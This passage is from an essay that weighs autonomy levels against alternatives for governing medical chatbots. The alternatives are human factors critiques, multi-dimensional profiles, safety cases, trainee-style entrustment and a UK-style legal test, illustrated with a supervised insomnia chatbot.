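This matters more for chatbots if developers assign the levels, as carmakers do. The maker of the home chatbot in Example D could call it an assistant whose answers the user must verify, which would make a frightened person with chest pain formally responsible for checking a diagnosis. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the level, but that body would still need a rule about which duties a patient can reasonably take on.

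The third step fails because the supervision a tool needs also depends on how much harm its mistakes could do. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* gives the example of two tools at the same autonomy level, one that writes administrative summaries for staff and one that explains a clinical trial to people deciding whether to take part. A poor explanation can lead someone to accept a risk they did not understand, which is worse than the staff time a poor summary may waste. The paper therefore puts autonomy and impact on separate axes and uses both to decide how strict the checks should be.

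Supervision also depends on whether a system's permissions match its capability. Zheng and colleagues compare AI agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a task but still need approval for it. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) similarly distinguishes between self-sufficiency (a machine's ability to take care of itself) and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control).

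A machine's freedom can be out of line with its abilities in two ways. Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Under-reliance means holding back a machine that could do more, as NASA did with its early Mars rovers. A large team of engineers directed the rovers closely because a failure would have been so expensive.

A single level can hide differences in how reliably chatbots recognise emergencies. Two insomnia chatbots designed to call a therapist when they need help might both be "Level 3", even if one recognises nearly every emergency and the other misses half of them. The second chatbot needs a therapist watching it, but its level doesn't show that.

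Another problem with the fourth step is that people tend to read a higher number as a better product. J3016 explicitly rejects that reading, but a clinic may still pay more for a "Level 4" chatbot than for a "Level 2" one, even if its patients would do better with a therapist in the session.

### The dispute in human factors research

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were arguing about levels of autonomy before SAE published its own. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon such levels. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator.

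The task force also objected that levels imply a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a computer may handle some functions while a person handles others, so one system can be at several levels at once. Despite these objections, the task force thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven automated functions such as automatic take-off and landing.

The task force proposed replacing levels with three ways of looking at each design. Designers would consider how people and computers share the work at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how that division changes during a mission. They would also set out the trade-offs, such as the one between the best performance in expected situations and resilience in unexpected ones.

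The second view would suit the insomnia chatbot well, because no single level describes the whole course of treatment. A therapist might conduct the first assessment, leave the routine sessions to the chatbot, and return if the patient stops improving.

Bradshaw and colleagues supported the recommendation and added their own objections. They argued that it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous, and that levels give designers too little guidance. They also pointed out that good teamwork involves more than dividing up a task. People need to see what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it when necessary. For example, a therapist with a clearly defined role may still be unable to perform it if an alert comes with no explanation.

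Some of these criticisms apply less to J3016, which assigns levels to features and pairs them with an operating domain. But it doesn't cover how well the person and the system work together.

The argument resumed in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which opened with an article by David Kaber. He wanted to keep levels but make them more detailed, because experiments on how they affect people had given inconsistent results. For example, he would add to the SAE scale each level's effects on the driver's performance, workload and awareness of the situation, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarises the proposal and the replies.

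Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. Much of the evidence for levels came from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation tends to help people while it works but leave them worse off when it fails. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. Among those four, routine performance improved with more automation in one, worsened in another and was unrelated to it in the other two.

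They also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. The degree of automation was not consistently related to the operators' performance or workload. The operators were more aware of the situation with more automation, the opposite of what the laboratory findings suggest. The five experiments give little reason to rely on levels for predictions about complex work, though they are too few to prove that levels never predict anything there.

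Jamieson and Skraaning also describe airlines' experience with levels. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines began with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots but dropped it after using it, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a single order. The revised policies let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. A chatbot that can separately give advice, draft messages and book appointments has much the same structure.

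Others defended levels, usually with changes. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. According to Kaber's summary, Mica Endsley also found levels useful but wanted a broader model that included the interface and how people interact with the system. Missy Cummings thought levels were useful only for classifying systems. Catherine Burns, in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), agrees with Kaber's article but calls for richer models and more studies of people at work.

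Kaber later recommended a compromise. Designers would use levels early on to identify possible divisions of labour. In detailed design they would consider his more detailed version of levels alongside other methods, and in testing and operation they would rely mainly on those other methods. This approach makes sense in health care too. A level can help a clinic decide that a therapist should watch the insomnia chatbot, but the clinic has to measure how many errors the therapist catches, because the level can't predict that.

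### A profile on several dimensions

One alternative to a single number is to describe a system on several dimensions, as *Toward Autonomous Clinics* does for clinical robots. The first four rows of the profile below apply the paper's dimensions to the insomnia chatbot in Example B. The other rows add the operating domain, possible harm, fallback and safe stop.

| Dimension | Insomnia chatbot with a therapist watching |
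|---|---|
| Sensing and acting | Reads and writes text and can alert the therapist, but cannot see or hear the patient |
| Advice | Explains insomnia, questions unhelpful beliefs and sets a sleep schedule, but does not advise on drugs |
| Progress without a person | Can complete a session unless the therapist steps in, and needs no approval for individual messages |
| Human authority | Therapist can stop the next message or take over, and the patient can leave or ignore the advice |
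| Operating domain | Adults with insomnia and no suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania |
| Possible harm | Slight from a poor sleep tip, serious from an unsuitable schedule, and possibly fatal from a bad reply to a remark about suicide |
| Fallback | Therapist takes over immediately, if free to do so |
| Safe stop | Patient is in contact with someone who can help |

This chatbot is at Level 2 on Festor and colleagues' scale. The level correctly indicates that a therapist watches throughout, but it doesn't indicate that the patient reads each message before the therapist can correct it. It also doesn't reflect how many sessions the therapist is watching. If the clinic asked the therapist to watch four at once, the chatbot might still be called Level 2, but the fallback would be much weaker.

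The profile also draws attention to the sleep schedule. These schedules often restrict time in bed, which can make patients sleepier during the day at first. That could be dangerous for a lorry driver, and the therapist isn't watching when the patient drives to work. The clinic could require the therapist to approve each schedule before the patient receives it, while the rest of the conversation continues live. A single level for the whole chatbot can't represent that arrangement.

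A profile takes longer to write and read than a number, and it makes products harder to compare. One chatbot may have the better fallback and another the narrower domain, leaving the clinic to decide which matters more. Lawmakers also need thresholds, which a profile doesn't provide.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* then sorts systems into four levels: low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy. Greater competence raises a system's level, and more human intervention lowers it. A highly skilled robot under close supervision could therefore share a level with a simpler one that works mostly alone, even though the separate dimensions are meant to reveal that kind of difference.

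### A scope of practice with a safety case

A scope of practice sets out what members of a health profession may do. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital could write one for AI. Staff divide the work into tasks, such as summarising records, reviewing medicines or recommending treatment. They give each task a provisional tier based on its risk and urgency, how easily someone can check the result, and how much the task depends on a doctor's knowledge of the context. They then ask whether anything calls for closer review, such as the chance of irreversible harm. Finally, they decide who may act on the output, who supervises, and when a second person must review it.

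The result still includes tiers, but they describe tasks rather than the whole product. Tier 0 is for high-stakes judgements that doctors must not delegate, and Tier 1 is for low-risk work they can easily check, such as drafting documents. A hospital could place two of the insomnia chatbot's tasks in different tiers without deciding how autonomous the chatbot is overall.

Liu and Liu pair this kind of document with a safety case. *Artificial intelligence in health care* defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a defined environment. Writing one helps developers expose assumptions they might otherwise leave unstated. For the insomnia chatbot, one such assumption is that the therapist will read an alert within seconds. The developers would need evidence from real shifts to support it.

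The argument may also stop holding for a particular patient. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that a change in a patient's condition can make an AI system unsuitable for autonomous use, even if its software hasn't changed. The paper proposes a safety case that covers when the system should lose authority, who reviews its work and how quickly they must respond. An insomnia patient might do well for three weeks, then lose their job and start to feel hopeless. The chatbot should then have fewer permissions with that patient, whatever its record with others.

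This approach suits chatbots well because it can handle different tasks, different degrees of harm and the difference between capability and permission. Its main drawback is that someone has to write the documents, keep them up to date and check the evidence, and a small clinic may have nobody able to do so. A developer writing its own safety case also has a reason to present the evidence favourably, so independent review is important. Liu and Liu acknowledge that researchers still have to test how much work the method takes and how it affects care.

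### Entrustment, as with trainee doctors

Hospitals already give trainee doctors more independence in stages. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed organising these stages around "entrustable professional activities", units of work such as admitting a patient or handing one over to the next shift. For each activity, a trainee typically starts by watching, then works with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby, then alone, and finally may supervise others.

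The method doesn't require one level for the whole person, so a trainee may admit patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room for a difficult procedure. It also bases permission on observed work. Supervisors consider whether trainees get the right answer and whether they recognise their limits and ask for help, which a chatbot in an on-call tier must also be able to do.

The pilot programs in Utah also relax supervision in stages, based partly on the number of cases. A supervisor who has watched a trainee badly mishandle one case, however, can hold that trainee back regardless of the total.

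The comparison with trainees has limits. A trainee who has treated fifty patients well has probably learned things that will help with the next, and is unlikely to lose that knowledge suddenly. A chatbot may handle fifty cases well and fail on the next because the patient words the problem differently. Its developer can also replace the underlying model, and its past record may then no longer apply. A chatbot can repeat the same mistake with thousands of patients on the same day, far more than a trainee could treat.

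Chatbots also have some advantages as trainees. Evaluators can test one on thousands of invented cases before patients use it, and repeat the whole test after every update. The main burden is observing real cases, which takes time from the experienced clinicians whom the chatbot was supposed to relieve.

### The legal approach in the UK

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly distinguishes self-driving vehicles from other vehicles, and doesn't use the driving levels. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must have a feature that its makers intend for autonomous travel, and it must be able to travel that way safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

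The government authorises vehicles that pass and specifies where and in what circumstances they may drive themselves. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle can travel without anyone ready to take the controls, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

Other authorised vehicles have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits at the controls without driving. They generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle signals them to take over, they have a set period before they become responsible for the driving again, and the vehicle must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The Act therefore allows handovers but, unlike Level 3, doesn't make safety depend on them.

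The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so little is known yet about how well it works.

A similar law for chatbots would establish whether a system is meant to work without a professional watching and, if so, who is responsible for it. The insomnia chatbot would not count as autonomous while a therapist watched it live. If the therapist were only on call, the company would need authorisation, and the therapist would not be to blame for anything the chatbot wrote before they were called. The prescription chatbot would also need authorisation before routine renewals could go straight to the pharmacy, and Doctronic has already accepted the kind of responsibility an authorised entity would have.

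The home chatbot is harder to classify because it controls nothing. Copying the Act's wording would leave it out, as J3016 does. Lawmakers would have to extend the test to advice that people are likely to follow without a professional's help. They could then require either authorisation or marketing that doesn't invite such reliance.

A yes-or-no test is also easier for the public to understand. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that consumers are often confused about what automated cars can do, and suggests telling them whether they are "driving" or "riding". Patients could likewise be told whether a professional is checking the chatbot's answers. Most patients would find that more useful than a number from 0 to 5, although a clinic would need more detail to plan its staffing.

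The legal approach needs a safety standard and a regulator with the skill to test systems and the power to investigate failures. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The obvious equivalent for therapy is a careful and competent therapist, but a regulator would have trouble applying that standard to individual replies, because even the clinicians who rated *DistressBench* could hardly agree on them.
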